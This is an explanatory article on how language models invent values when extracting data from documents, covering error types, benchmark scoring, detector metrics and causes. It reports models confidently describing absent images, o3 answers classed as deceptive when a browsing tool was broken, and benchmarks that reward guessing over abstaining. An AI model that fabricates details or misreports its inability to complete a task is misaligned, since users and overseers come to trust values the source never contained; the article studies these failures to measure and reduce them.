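# Detecting fabricated details in information that language models extract from text

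## What information extraction is and what counts as a fabricated detail

Information extraction is the task of turning a text into specified pieces of data, such as the date in a court notice or the total on an invoice. Until recently, office workers did this by hand, reading filings, insurance claims and purchase orders and keying the values into a database, as Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExtractBench*, a test collection of business documents. Companies increasingly use large language models for this work. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They are quick to set up for a new kind of document, but they sometimes return a name, date or amount that the document does not contain.

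An extraction task starts from a schema, the list of things to look for. Each entry, called a field, has a name, a type such as "date" or "number", and often a description in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues point out that one schema usually serves many documents of the same kind, so one invoice schema has to fit every vendor's invoices. Some documents will therefore lack values for some fields, and the right output for those fields is null, which explicitly marks the value as absent from the text.

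The following notice is an invented example, as are the people in it.

> **Notice of hearing.** Issued 2 April 2026. The tribunal will hear the appeal of Helen Marsh in Leeds on 14 May 2026. The parties must attend in person. The presiding judge will open the hearing at 10 a.m.

Suppose a law firm wants four fields from every notice like this one: the hearing date, the city, the presiding judge and the hearing type ("in person" or "virtual"). This notice supplies three of them, but it mentions a presiding judge without giving the name. *SAFEPASSAGE* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of extraction from Canadian refugee decisions, used a similar schema.

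### From document to data

The model receives the document, the schema and a set of instructions as one long input, the prompt. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), who extract data from invoices and receipts in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, write each step as

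P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, S, I, x)

This is the probability of the next token tᵢ, given the tokens already written, the schema S, the instructions I and the document x. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete. Ordinary software then parses the answer into data, usually in JSON, a common format for labelled values. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), uses this product to define generative extraction.

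Researchers mostly work with a token's log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. This is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about −3 for a probability of 0.05. A token can have a log-probability close to zero, meaning that it was a likely continuation, even if the document does not support it. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025), a study of legal documents, concluded that a model can be very confident about an incorrect extraction.

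At the judge field, the model can continue with null or with the start of a name. The notice makes some continuations more likely than others, but the model still draws on its whole vocabulary, so it can produce a name that appears nowhere in the notice. Training and prompting determine why it sometimes produces such a name instead of null. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) lists words and participants that do not exist in the text among the common faults of generative methods. Models can also alter text they are asked to copy. When Barrow and colleagues had models copy out the passage supporting each value, the models corrected misspellings and capitalization, and occasionally added or dropped whole words.

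Earlier extraction systems could not generate text freely. The first ones used hand-written rules, templates and dictionaries, and later ones learned statistical patterns from documents that people had annotated. A common design labelled every word. In the scheme that Xu, Chen and colleagues describe, the labels mark the beginning, inside or end of an item, a single-word item, or a word outside any item. In the notice, "Helen" is the beginning of a person's name, "Marsh" is the end of it, "Leeds" is a single-word place, and "tribunal" is outside any item. The output consists only of stretches of text from the notice. Such a system could mistake Helen Marsh for the judge or miss Leeds, but it could not return a judge called David Renshaw, because that name does not appear in the notice.

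That guarantee had limits. *Doc2Dict* (Townsend, Ito-Fisher and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pipeline as labelling followed by a standardising step, which might convert dates to one format. That conversion can go wrong. A field with fixed options is also a partial exception, because a classifier can choose "virtual" when nothing in the text supports it. But for names, places and amounts, the old design made invention impossible.

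Developers gave up copy-only extraction largely to save labour, since somebody had to mark the relevant words in the training documents. Townsend and colleagues instead trained a language model on existing database records to write the JSON directly. Current models don't need even that training. Barrow and colleagues note that a new task takes only a new prompt and schema, but that there is no guarantee in advance that the output is based on the document. Copy-only methods are still used where that guarantee is essential. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a project on answering questions from research papers, tests systems that select sentences or tokens from the source, and so cannot add words, alongside language models that are told to return passages verbatim but can still add words.

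In their documentation for *structured outputs*, Anthropic and OpenAI both promise answers that always fit the schema. Anthropic does this through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. The guarantee covers an answer's form but not its content, since "David Renshaw" is a valid entry in a text field. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17 to 31% of individual values wrong. That range includes every kind of wrong value, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

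A schema can even rule out the right answer. A sample schema in Barrow and colleagues' paper allows the month and day of a date to be null but requires a first and last name for the presiding judge. Null would be the correct answer for the Leeds notice, but it would violate this schema.

### Four outputs for one notice

The table shows a correct output for the invented notice and three outputs with one error each.

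| Field | Correct | Fabricated detail | Misplaced value | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing date | 2026-05-14 | 2026-05-14 | 2026-05-14 | 2026-05-14 |
| City | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds |
| Presiding judge | null | David Renshaw | Helen Marsh | null |
| Hearing type | in person | in person | in person | null |

A fabricated detail is a value presented as extracted that the source text neither states nor entails. A misplaced value appears in the source but belongs to a different field, person or event, as with Helen Marsh, who is the appellant. Giving 2 April, the day of issue, as the hearing date would be the same mistake. An omission is a missing or null answer where the source gives a value, as with the hearing type in the last column.

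All of these errors occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that the characteristic failure on dense forms is inventing values for blank fields, and they also list missed checkboxes and plausible values in the wrong field. These errors have different consequences. If the judge field is null, someone at the law firm may ring the tribunal, whereas a false name looks complete and goes into the case file.

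A text can entail a value without stating it. The notice contains neither the string "2026-05-14" nor the term "hearing type", but both values are correct because the notice leaves no other reasonable reading. Researchers differ on which unstated values a model may supply. Hemmer and colleagues accept a value from the model only if it appears verbatim in the scanned text, and use separate software to calculate values such as a tax amount from a net total and a tax rate. Their verbatim rule suits short values such as amounts, but they acknowledge that it is harder to apply to addresses and long item names.

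The opposite problem is reading too much into the text. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) tested models on recipes for making zeolites, a class of porous minerals. The models often returned implicit information that the human annotators had deliberately excluded. They seemed to fill gaps using knowledge of how such experiments usually go. A chemist might find these additions sensible, but they are fabricated details if the text does not entail them.

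Published error counts do not always follow these divisions, so two studies can report hallucination rates for the same task but count different things. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), whose *ExtractBench* is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, record a hallucination when the correct answer is null and the model gives a value. Helen Marsh in the judge field is a hallucination by that rule, and Barrow and colleagues instruct their automated grader to treat a claimant listed as judge in the same way. Ferguson and colleagues would count a hearing date of 15 May, which does not appear in the notice, as an "accuracy" error because a correct date exists. Under the definitions above, however, 15 May is the fabricated detail and Helen Marsh is a misplaced value.

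### Faithful to the source, or true

Faithfulness is agreement with the source text, while factuality is agreement with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is organized around this distinction. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides faithfulness errors further, and its categories "baseless information" and "information omission" are close to two of the errors in the table. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that some researchers also use "faithfulness" for whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal process, which is a separate question from whether an extracted detail agrees with the source.

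An extracted value can be true and still be unfaithful to the source text. Suppose that David Renshaw will preside in Leeds on 14 May, as he has for years, but the model supplies his name from its training text. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a starker example in *HalluLens*. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Although the Games were held in Paris, the answer contradicts the document, and Bang and colleagues class it as a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, likewise allow that added content may be accurate but unsupported by the source.

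Extraction has to be judged by faithfulness to the document because the request is about the document. If the firm wants to know which notices failed to name a judge, a true name from the model's memory hides the omission. Faithfulness is also easier to check. Anyone holding the notice can see that Renshaw is not in it, while finding out who will preside means asking the tribunal. Bang and colleagues point out that factuality needs an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. The name was also true only by luck. If Renshaw were ill that week, the model could still return the same name, and nothing in the output would show that it was wrong.

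A correct guess at the judge's name helps a firm fill its calendar, but the firm can get the same help by looking the name up in the tribunal's list and recording where it came from. A name in the extraction output appears to come from the notice, so a colleague who relies on it will believe that the tribunal put it in writing.

A faithful extraction reproduces mistakes in the document itself. If a clerk typed 14 May instead of 24 May, the extraction returns 14 May.

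### Hallucination, confabulation and hedged answers

Most research on these errors calls them "hallucinations". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) presents as standard the definition "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source", and later authors widened the term to include all factual errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want to confine the term to confident errors, excluding answers that contain a hedge, a word or phrase such as "possibly" or "I think" that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim.

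That proposal may suit question answering, where the reader sees the hedge, but it fits extraction badly. If a model writes that the judge is "possibly David Renshaw" and software copies only the name into the judge field, the hedge is lost.

"Confabulation" is used even less consistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices). Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite, an error that survives every rephrasing and every change of settings. *ReFACT* (2025) uses it for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes. *Confabulation* (2024) defends the term, arguing that it avoids suggesting that a model perceives things and better signals the absence of malicious intent.

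"Fabrication" has some support too. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) proposes "fact fabrication" as a replacement, and Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". The drawback is that the word suggests intent. In "fabricated detail", it describes only the relation between a value and its source text, not the model's intent, its confidence, or whether a second run would return the same value.

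## How fabrication and its detection are scored

To score an extraction, researchers compare the model's output with a reference answer, field by field. People produce the reference by filling in the schema for each test document or by checking a software-drafted version. Each field in the reference holds either a value or null. The model can return a value, return null, or omit the field's name (its key) from the JSON.

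| | Model returns the reference value | Model returns another value | Model returns null | Model leaves out the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference has a value | Correct | Fabricated detail or misplaced value | Omission | Omission |
| Reference is null | – | Fabricated detail or misplaced value | Correct | Correct, or a format error if the schema requires the key |

The comparison alone cannot distinguish a fabricated detail from a misplaced value. "David Renshaw" and "Helen Marsh" are both wrong answers for the judge in Leeds, and someone has to search the notice to tell which name was fabricated and which was misplaced.

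That extra step can change the count substantially. *Demystifying Funding* (2026), a project that extracts details such as award amounts and durations from documents about UK funding, sorted all 60 errors from its best configuration. In 47 of them, the model returned a value where the reference was null. Seventeen of those values were correct for a different field, such as the total budget given as the maximum award. The project classed the other 30 as hallucinations, but three came from the document's metadata table and one from an unrelated passage. Only 26 of the 47 had no basis anywhere in the document.

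### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Two benchmarks are named *ExtractBench*. Ferguson and colleagues published one in February 2026, and Zhang and colleagues published the other in July. They treat empty fields differently, and neither has a fabrication rate as its main result.

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish null from a missing key, because null is an explicit answer, whereas a key may be missing only because the output ended early. They record an omission when the key is missing and the reference has a value. They ran six models on each of 35 PDFs, for a total of 210 attempts. The PDFs contain 12,867 reference values.

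Only 107 of those attempts produced valid JSON, and 4.6% of all field checks passed. The low pass rate has little to do with fabrication. One schema, for US company filings, has 369 fields and accounts for 84% of the checks, and no model produced valid output for it. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had a misplaced comma and 20 came from documents that exceeded a provider's page limit. Turning on the providers' schema-enforcing modes reduced the number of valid outputs to 77, partly because providers rejected some schemas as too complex. When the JSON was valid, 72.9% of fields passed, although those documents tended to be easier. The scoring software can separate invented values from missing ones, but the published pass rates combine them. The six models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

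Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 documents with 4,869 pages. They score a missing key as null and give credit for a correct null. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. For an extractor, precision is the share of returned fields that are correct, and recall is the share of expected fields that the system got right. A value for a blank field, a null where the document has a value, and a wrong value all lower both precision and recall. For a detector, precision and recall describe its flags instead.

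Suppose a form has 60 completed fields and 40 blank ones. One model's only errors are returning null for ten completed fields, and another's are inventing values for ten blank ones. If correct nulls earn credit, each model gets 90 of the 100 fields right and scores 90% on precision, recall and F1. A more traditional count, which includes only actual values, would distinguish the two models. The first would have 100% precision and 83% recall, and the second would have 86% precision and 100% recall.

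In the July benchmark, precision and recall differ only for repeated records, such as the rows of a long table. Missing rows lower recall, and extra rows lower precision. On documents of more than 50 pages, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall, so its main problem was missing rows. Extra rows are weaker evidence of fabrication because they can be duplicates.

Overall F1 ranged from 47.9% to 95.6%. A product of LlamaIndex, which also built the benchmark, scored highest, and the coding agent Codex came second with 93.6%. On dense forms, where Zhang and colleagues consider invented values for blank fields the typical failure, scores ranged from 54.4% to 95.5%. Even on these forms, a low score need not mean fabrication. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields because it returned nothing.

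### Measures that isolate fabrication

The simplest way to isolate fabrication is to look only at fields that the document leaves empty. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian outpatient prescriptions, reports the share of these fields that a model also leaves blank. One minus this share is the rate at which the model fills them in. A model that never answered would get a perfect score, so the benchmark also reports how often each model attempts fields that are present, with separate figures for clear and hard-to-read ones.

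*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms and reports that most models recognized at least 85% of empty fields, which it counts as good performance. At 85%, a form with 20 empty fields would have three false entries on average, which may be too many for someone using the data.

A measure restricted to empty fields misses an invented value in a completed field, such as 15 May for the hearing date in Leeds. The "factual rate" in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) has the same gap. It is the share of returned values for which the reference has any value at all, so 15 May would count as factual. The disagreement appears only in a separate similarity score, which also reflects spelling differences and misplaced values. Counting all fabricated details therefore requires covering completed fields too and checking each wrong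 value against the document.

The denominator matters as well. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product information, defines its hallucination rate as

HR = (number of valid outputs with at least one violation) / (number of valid outputs)

A violation can be an answer where the model should have abstained, a citation of a source it did not have, or a wrong value. The violation rate excludes outputs that break the schema. If 20 of 100 outputs break the schema and 8 of the other 80 contain a violation, the rate is 10%. A system that tends to break the schema on difficult cases will therefore look better than it is, so *EviBench* advises reading the rate together with the share of valid outputs.

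Some benchmarks cannot test whether a model invents a value when the text has none. In *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), all 995 test messages contain every value that the schema requests, so null is never the right answer. To compare prompts, *LLMStructBench* deducts two points for a missing value and one for a wrong value, so even a wrong guess scores better than a null. The paper also argues that a wrong value can silently corrupt later steps and that a missing key is often less serious, which would favour the opposite weighting.

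A per-field rate can also obscure how many documents contain at least one error. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right when extracting personal information, but got every field right in only 46% of its outputs.

### Scoring a detector

A detector tries to find the bad values among those a model has extracted. Some detectors only flag or accept each value. Others score how suspect each value is, and the user chooses a threshold above which to flag it.

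Suppose for now that every value is either fabricated or correct. A true positive (TP) is a fabricated value that the detector flags, and a false positive (FP) is a correct value that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a fabricated value that the detector accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a correct value that it accepts.

| Measure | Formula or definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged values that are fabricated |
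| Recall | TP / (TP + FN), the share of fabricated values that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct values that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
| AUROC | The probability that a random fabricated value gets a higher suspicion score than a random correct one, counting ties as half |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
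| Coverage | Accepted values / all values |
| Selective risk | Wrong values among those accepted / accepted values |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | The average selective risk as coverage rises from the most trusted value to all values |

Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more fabrications but usually raises more false alarms. AUROC does not require a threshold. It measures how well the scores rank fabricated values above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many false alarms a user would get at a given threshold.

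Calibration error applies to detectors that give a probability. Researchers sort the values into bins by confidence, for example 80% to 90%. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of values that are correct. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of values in it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated citations, rates an error below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable.

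A well-calibrated detector is not necessarily useful. If 95% of all values are correct and a detector gives every value a confidence of 95%, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives correct and incorrect values the same confidence.

The risk-coverage curve starts from a ranking of the values from most to least trusted. Suppose someone accepts only the most trusted value, then the top two, and so on to the end of the list, noting the selective risk each time. If rₖ is the share of wrong values among the k most trusted, the area under the curve for n values is

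AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

A lower area is better. If one of four values is wrong, a detector that ranks it last gets (0 + 0 + 0 + ¼) / 4, or about 0.06, while one that ranks it first gets (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) / 4, or about 0.52. The area also depends on how many values are wrong, so areas from different datasets are not directly comparable.

### Why precision falls when fabrications are rare

If a model extracts 1,000 values and 50 are fabricated, a detector that catches 86% of fabricated values and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will catch 43 and raise 19 false alarms. Of its 62 flags, 43 are right, so its precision is 69%. It accepts the other 938 values, 7 of which are fabricated, so coverage is 93.8% and selective risk is about 0.7%, down from 5% without the detector.

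If a better extractor fabricates only 10 values in 1,000, the detector catches about 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 values, which is still about 20 false alarms. Precision falls to about 30%, although the detector has not changed.

| Fabricated values in 1,000 | Expected catches | Expected false alarms | Precision | Fabrications among accepted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 430 | 10 | 98% | 70 of 560 |
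| 50 | 43 | 19 | 69% | 7 of 938 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 19.8 | 30% | about 1 of 972 |

In general, if π is the share of fabricated values, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Researchers build many test sets with roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases, as in the first row of the table. A user who reads "98% precision" in such a study and applies the detector to a good extractor may find that most of the detector's flags are wrong. F1 falls too, from 0.91 in the first row to 0.45 in the last. AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so they carry over better to a new setting, but a reader has to combine them with an estimate of π to judge what share of the flags is correct.

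The share of bad citations has a large effect on the precision of real detectors too. In the main test set of *HALLMARK*, about 54% of the citations are bad. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones, so its precision was about 87%. If only 5% of the citations were bad, the same two rates would give a precision of about 24%. False-positive rates among the 13 tools in the main comparison ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. *HALLMARK* concludes that this rate limits the tools' use more than recall does, because a person has to check every flag.

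Natural cases can be rarer still. *HALLMARK* cites an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. At such rates, the tolerable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed fabrication would do.

### Errors in the tests themselves

All of these measures assume that the reference answers are correct. Goh and Mueller report that every public extraction benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. They give examples instead of error rates, and they work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such mistakes. Still, even a few wrong labels can greatly distort the scores when fabrications are rare.

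Suppose a model fabricates 10 of the 1,000 values it extracts, and the reference answers are wrongly null for 20 others that it extracted correctly. Scoring against the reference will then count 30 fabrications, three times the true number. A detector that catches 8 of the 10 real fabrications and accepts the 20 correct values will appear to have a recall of 27% instead of 80%.

The two ExtractBench teams guarded against this in different ways. Three annotators spent 67.9 hours on the February benchmark, but Ferguson and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed. For most ordinary business documents in the July benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems, provisionally accepted answers on which all the systems agreed, and sent the rest for review. They chose systems from different model families because similar systems make similar mistakes. This method can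 still let fabricated details through, because if every system fills a blank field with the same plausible value, that value can become the reference answer. This is less likely for the scanned forms, where a person checked every field.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. For some checkboxes, Zhang and colleagues accept either null or "false" when the box is empty. In *HALLMARK*, the top-ranked tool depended on whether a real paper cited with inaccurate details counted as a hallucination.

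Even with a perfect reference, a benchmark needs a way to decide whether two answers match. Ferguson and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare free text and pair up items in lists. Another Google model ranked first, which may be a coincidence, but any leniency or bias in the judge directly affects the scores. Simple rules can also be too lenient. For fields that allow typing errors, the February benchmark accepts strings that are at least 80% similar. "2026-05-14" and "2026-05-15" differ in one character out of ten, so a wrong hearing date would pass if a schema treated dates this way.

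Zhang and colleagues do not use language-model judges. They convert dates and spaces to a common form, then require an exact match for nearly all fields. Their scores are reproducible, but some harmless differences count as errors, such as the number 1000 and the text "1,000". Counting every mismatch as a fabrication would therefore overstate how often models fabricate.

Test documents may also have been part of a model's training text. The February benchmark includes public company filings, a 2003 Boeing credit agreement and well-known research papers. A model that remembers such a document can return the right borrower or author without finding it on the page, and this will be scored as successful extraction. The same model might do worse on a private contract it has never seen. Most of the language models tested in *HALLMARK* flagged genuine papers too readily if they were published after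 the model's training ended, which is some evidence that memory affects detectors too. *HALLMARK* includes unique marker words in its test data, so reproducing one shows that a model has seen the benchmark before.

Many of the fabrications in detector tests are artificial. In *Mycelium*, a review of how researchers test hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) divide benchmarks into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. In a natural benchmark, a model does its normal task and people mark the errors afterwards. A semi-natural benchmark also uses a model's own errors, but researchers provoke them, for instance by withholding the text needed to answer. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers write the errors or have a model write them. Synthetic errors are easy to produce and come with labels, but Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on them may not transfer to natural errors. A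 detector might learn to recognize how the text was edited instead of checking the content against the source.

Artificial errors can be easier to detect than natural ones. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) used incorrect answers at three levels of severity to test detectors that rely on a model's internal activity. Every detector did better as the errors became more severe. At the highest level, the best AUROC was 0.92 for mathematics, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. A researcher could therefore raise a detector's score considerably just by choosing more severe errors or an easier subject.

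Errors planted on purpose can also be harder to detect than real ones. In *HALLMARK*, fake citations collected from published papers usually have several defects, such as a wrong title and wrong authors, which give a checker more chances to notice a problem. Citations that the researchers altered on purpose rarely have more than one. Similarly, a change to one digit of an invoice total might be harder to spot than an invoice number that a model made up.

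Because of such differences, Belikova and Rykov advise against comparing detector scores from different benchmarks. In one of their examples, the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or whole sentences.

The best safeguard is to test on natural errors as well. For *HalluPeer*, a benchmark of unsupported claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on errors that a language model had inserted into reviews. The detector caught every error that experts had marked in authentic reviews. Such a result is stronger evidence when the test contains more natural errors. If a test had only 20, for example, a detector that caught them all could still have a true recall of about 83%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

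## Why models fill in details that the text does not contain

The Leeds notice mentions a presiding judge without naming one, so the judge field should be null. After writing the label "presiding judge", an extraction model can continue with null or with a quotation mark, which opens a piece of text. Suppose null has a probability of 40% and the quotation mark 60%. If the system picks the quotation mark, null is no longer possible. The model could still write "not stated", but a name follows such a label far more often, and a notice from Leeds makes an English name likely. After "David", a surname is the obvious continuation, and the field becomes "David Renshaw". The model produced this name by ordinary next-token prediction, and no step compared it with the notice.

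A model may also fail to find the judge's name for other reasons. Someone may have blacked it out, leaving a sentence that seems to need a name. The scan may be unreadable, or the only relevant sentence may be somewhere in 300 pages. If a program has cut off the second page, null is faithful to the text the model received, but it can still mislead the law firm into concluding that the tribunal named nobody. An extraction system therefore needs a separate way to report incomplete input.

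### Required fields and learned expectations

A schema that forbids null can make an invented name more likely. When constrained decoding blocks a token, it rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model is filling in the judge field for a text that doesn't name the judge, and it gives null a 40% probability and an opening quotation mark 60%. After the quotation mark, it writes a name 95% of the time and something like "not stated" 5% of the time. If the schema allows null, the chance of an invented name is 57%. If the schema requires text, the quotation mark becomes certain and the chance rises to 95%.

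This follows from how the decoding works, but the size of the effect in practice is conjecture. A model with a clear instruction to write "not stated" might do so nearly every time. Ferguson and colleagues reported how turning on schema enforcement affected the number of valid outputs, but did not report its effect on invented values. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* asked for JSON in every prompt, so it does not compare JSON with free text.

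Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about learned expectations in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They asked four fairly small models about invented people, companies and places, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. Because the subjects did not exist, any specific answer counted as a hallucination, such as placing the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States or naming Golan Vekstein as chief executive of the invented Dalete Systems.

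How often the models answered depended on the relation. A model represents each name internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single formula converts the vector of the subject, s, into a good approximation of the vector of the answer, o:

o ≈ Ws + b

Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and checked how well the formula worked on other real pairs. The better it worked for a relation, the more often the models answered questions about invented subjects, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. One possible reason is that the formula yields a plausible country for any building, even one that does not exist. They call this a hypothesis because they did not intervene in the models to test it. If it holds for extraction, a country field would be more prone to fabrication than a chief executive field, for which the formula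 fits less well. But their models had no document to read, and a document could change the result.

The zeolite study gave the models a text and told them to extract only what the sentence stated. Under the basic prompt, all six models still had higher recall than precision on the labels for experimental details, a sign that they returned more details than the annotators had marked. The study offers only one case as an example of filling gaps from background knowledge. Given a sentence in which samples were dispersed in a solution "and then stirred", a model returned "then" as the duration. Since "then" appears in the sentence, this is a misplaced value, and it looks more like the result of pressure to fill the duration field than of chemical knowledge. The study does not report how many such cases occurred. Asking the models to check their own answers for hallucinations brought only marginal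 gains.

### Missing files and images

When an upload fails, the model receives a request about a document but not the document itself. Researchers have tested this situation mostly with images. In a test reported in *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. The earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

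OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change in training that probably explains much of the drop. OpenAI gave the newer model tasks that it could not complete, in some cases because important content or a working tool was missing, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. When a browsing tool was broken, OpenAI classed 61% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. These tests closely resemble the training, so the improvement may be less general than it looks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 recognized 53% as unanswerable and o3 recognized 44%.

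Results from Stanford are much less favourable. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and put the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. These details included licence plates and expiry dates, which are typical extraction targets. Adding instructions common in model evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The questions and the criterion differ from OpenAI's, but the gap is wide enough that the 9% should not be taken as a general rate for missing inputs.

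The wording of the request also affects the answer. GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked as if the image were there. A prompt that presupposes an image thus seems to produce a different kind of answer from an open request to guess. "Extract the total from the attached invoice" also presupposes that the model has the invoice, even when the attachment has failed to load.

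Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to gaps in the training data. In ordinary training, every question comes with the right image, so nothing in the process determines what the model should do with a blank one. They propose that the model then answers as if it had an image typical of the question:

P(a | q, no image) = Σ P(a | q, v) × P(v | q)

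Here a is the answer, q is the question and v is a possible image. The sum runs over all the images that the question makes likely. The equivalent for a missing court notice would be an average over the notices that the model's training makes likely, most of which name a judge.

The formula is an assumption, but it has a testable consequence. If models invent answers because their training lacks certain cases, adding those cases should make them invent fewer. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image. The correct response to the last three was to decline. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on generic refusals did not have this effect, which supports the idea that models need examples of the specific kind of missing evidence.

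The training also led one of the models to wrongly decline some questions that did have the right image, between 3.5% and 25% of them across four runs. Most of the remaining unsupported answers involved a wrong image of the right kind. The equivalent in an office would be software attaching another customer's invoice, which would be harder for the model to handle than a blank page. It is unclear whether the same training would work as well for long text documents.

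Researchers do not yet know exactly what happens inside models in these cases. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found a recognizable pattern in a model's internal activity when it gives answers about absent images, and proposed two separate mechanisms for such answers.

Developers now routinely test how models respond to missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders and another 500 that required unavailable tools. The model scored 84.8% for not hallucinating, so the problem had shrunk but still remained.

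### The incentive to guess

OpenAI's training rewarded the model for admitting that something was missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the field does the opposite. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Its argument covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

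The first part shows that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one, so a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. The central result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's statements that are false. err_iiv is the model's error rate when its probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid and invalid statements. |V| / |E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of them appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

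This bound applies to facts that a model has to remember, not to the facts in the source text that extraction relies on. It helps explain why a judge's name that the model recalls is often wrong, but not why the model returns a name instead of null.

The second part addresses that question. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

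p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining, any guess that might be right has an expected score above zero. For example, if there is a 10% chance that David Renshaw is the judge, a model that names him scores 0.1 points on average, while a model that says it doesn't know scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

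Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

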